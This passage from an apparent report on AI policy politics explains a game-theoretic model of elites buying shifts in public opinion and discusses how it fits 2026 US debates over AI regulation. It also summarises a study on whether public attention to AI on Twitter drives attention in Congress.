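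- *p* is the share of the public that supports policy 1 over its opposite, policy 0.
- *s* is the state of the world, either 1 or 0, and the elite wants the policy with the same number.
- *π* is the probability that *s* will be 1 in any period.
- *H* is what the elite gains from getting the policy it wants.
- *c* is the cost of moving opinion from *p* to a new level, *p′*. It rises faster the further opinion moves.
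- *β* is how much the elite values the future compared with the present.

Suppose the elite wants policy 1, only 20% of the public supports it, and there is no later period. Let *H*, the policy's value to the elite, be 1, and let the cost of moving support from *p* to *p′* be *k*(*p′* − *p*)², where *k* measures how expensive persuasion is. The elite needs to raise support by 0.3 to reach half. If *k* is 20, this costs 20 × 0.3² = 1.8, which is more than the policy is worth, so the elite doesn't try to change public opinion. If new technology halves *k* to 10, the cost falls to 0.9 and the elite pays to persuade the public.

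The calculation changes when the elite also considers future costs. Suppose *k* is still 10, 80% of the public already supports the policy the elite wants, and there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next time. Leaving opinion alone costs nothing now, but reversing it later would cost 0.9, or 0.45 on average. If the elite instead reduces support to 70% now, at a cost of 0.1, reversing opinion later would cost only 0.4, or 0.2 on average, for a total of 0.3. An elite that values the future as much as the present therefore gains by weakening support for its own current policy.

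Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper. A divided public is useful to the elite because a small push can change the majority. But if two rival elites take turns in power, each may prefer a large majority that would be too expensive for the other to overturn. When the cost of persuasion, *k*, is 10 and there are no further periods to come, a majority of about 82% would be safe. When *k* is below 4, even unanimous support would not be safe, so very cheap persuasion makes an even split attractive again.

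AI politics fits parts of this model. Most people disagree with those who want light regulation, and Trump's preferred policy changed several times in 2026, so a public whose views were easy to change would have been useful to him. But the model's main assumption, that a leader needs majority support to enact a policy, doesn't hold here. Trump could postpone the May order, sign a weaker one and agree a voluntary accord without majority support for any of them. For Sacks or Musk, calling the president was far easier than persuading a third of the country. The model applies better to an act of Congress or a ballot measure on data centres, where majority support matters more.

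The model also assumes that opinion stays where the elite puts it, but in the one experiment that tested this, the effects of AI messages on policy views had faded within two months. An elite would therefore have to keep paying for persuasion to maintain the split. Kunievsky defines polarisation as an even split in the whole public, whether or not it follows party lines. If half of Republicans and half of Democrats supported a law, the model's polarisation would be at its maximum, but the position gap between the parties would be zero. There is no evidence that anyone has deliberately tried to divide the public over AI in the way the model describes.

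### Whether the public leads politicians

The public can also influence politicians. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public Twitter posts using the hashtag "#AI" with 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He counted posts weekly and tested whether changes in one group's attention predicted changes in another's.

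When public posts rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about AI 22.4% more than their average that week. When Congress posted more, public posts rose by only 2.4%. This suggests that Congress follows the public, and a second method that measured delayed effects gave a similar result. But members of Congress together wrote fewer than seven posts about AI in an average week, so a 22.4% increase is only about one and a half posts. So few posts would also be unlikely to shift a public total of 31,000 a week.

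Schiff warns that the link doesn't prove cause, since an outside event could have influenced both groups. People who post with an AI hashtag aren't typical voters, and many of them probably work in technology. Even if they did influence Congress, they would only have set its agenda, meaning the issues it pays attention to.

Public attention predicted congressional attention in posts about innovation and the economy, but the link wasn't statistically significant for posts about ethics or competition with other countries. Yet over the three years, competition grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of Congress's AI posts, and ethics from almost nothing to about half. Members of Congress must have picked up much of their interest in those subjects elsewhere, perhaps from experts, lobbyists, the press or one another. The argument about China that Trump used in May 2026 was therefore spreading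 in Congress well before most voters had an opinion on AI, and there is little sign that it came from the public.
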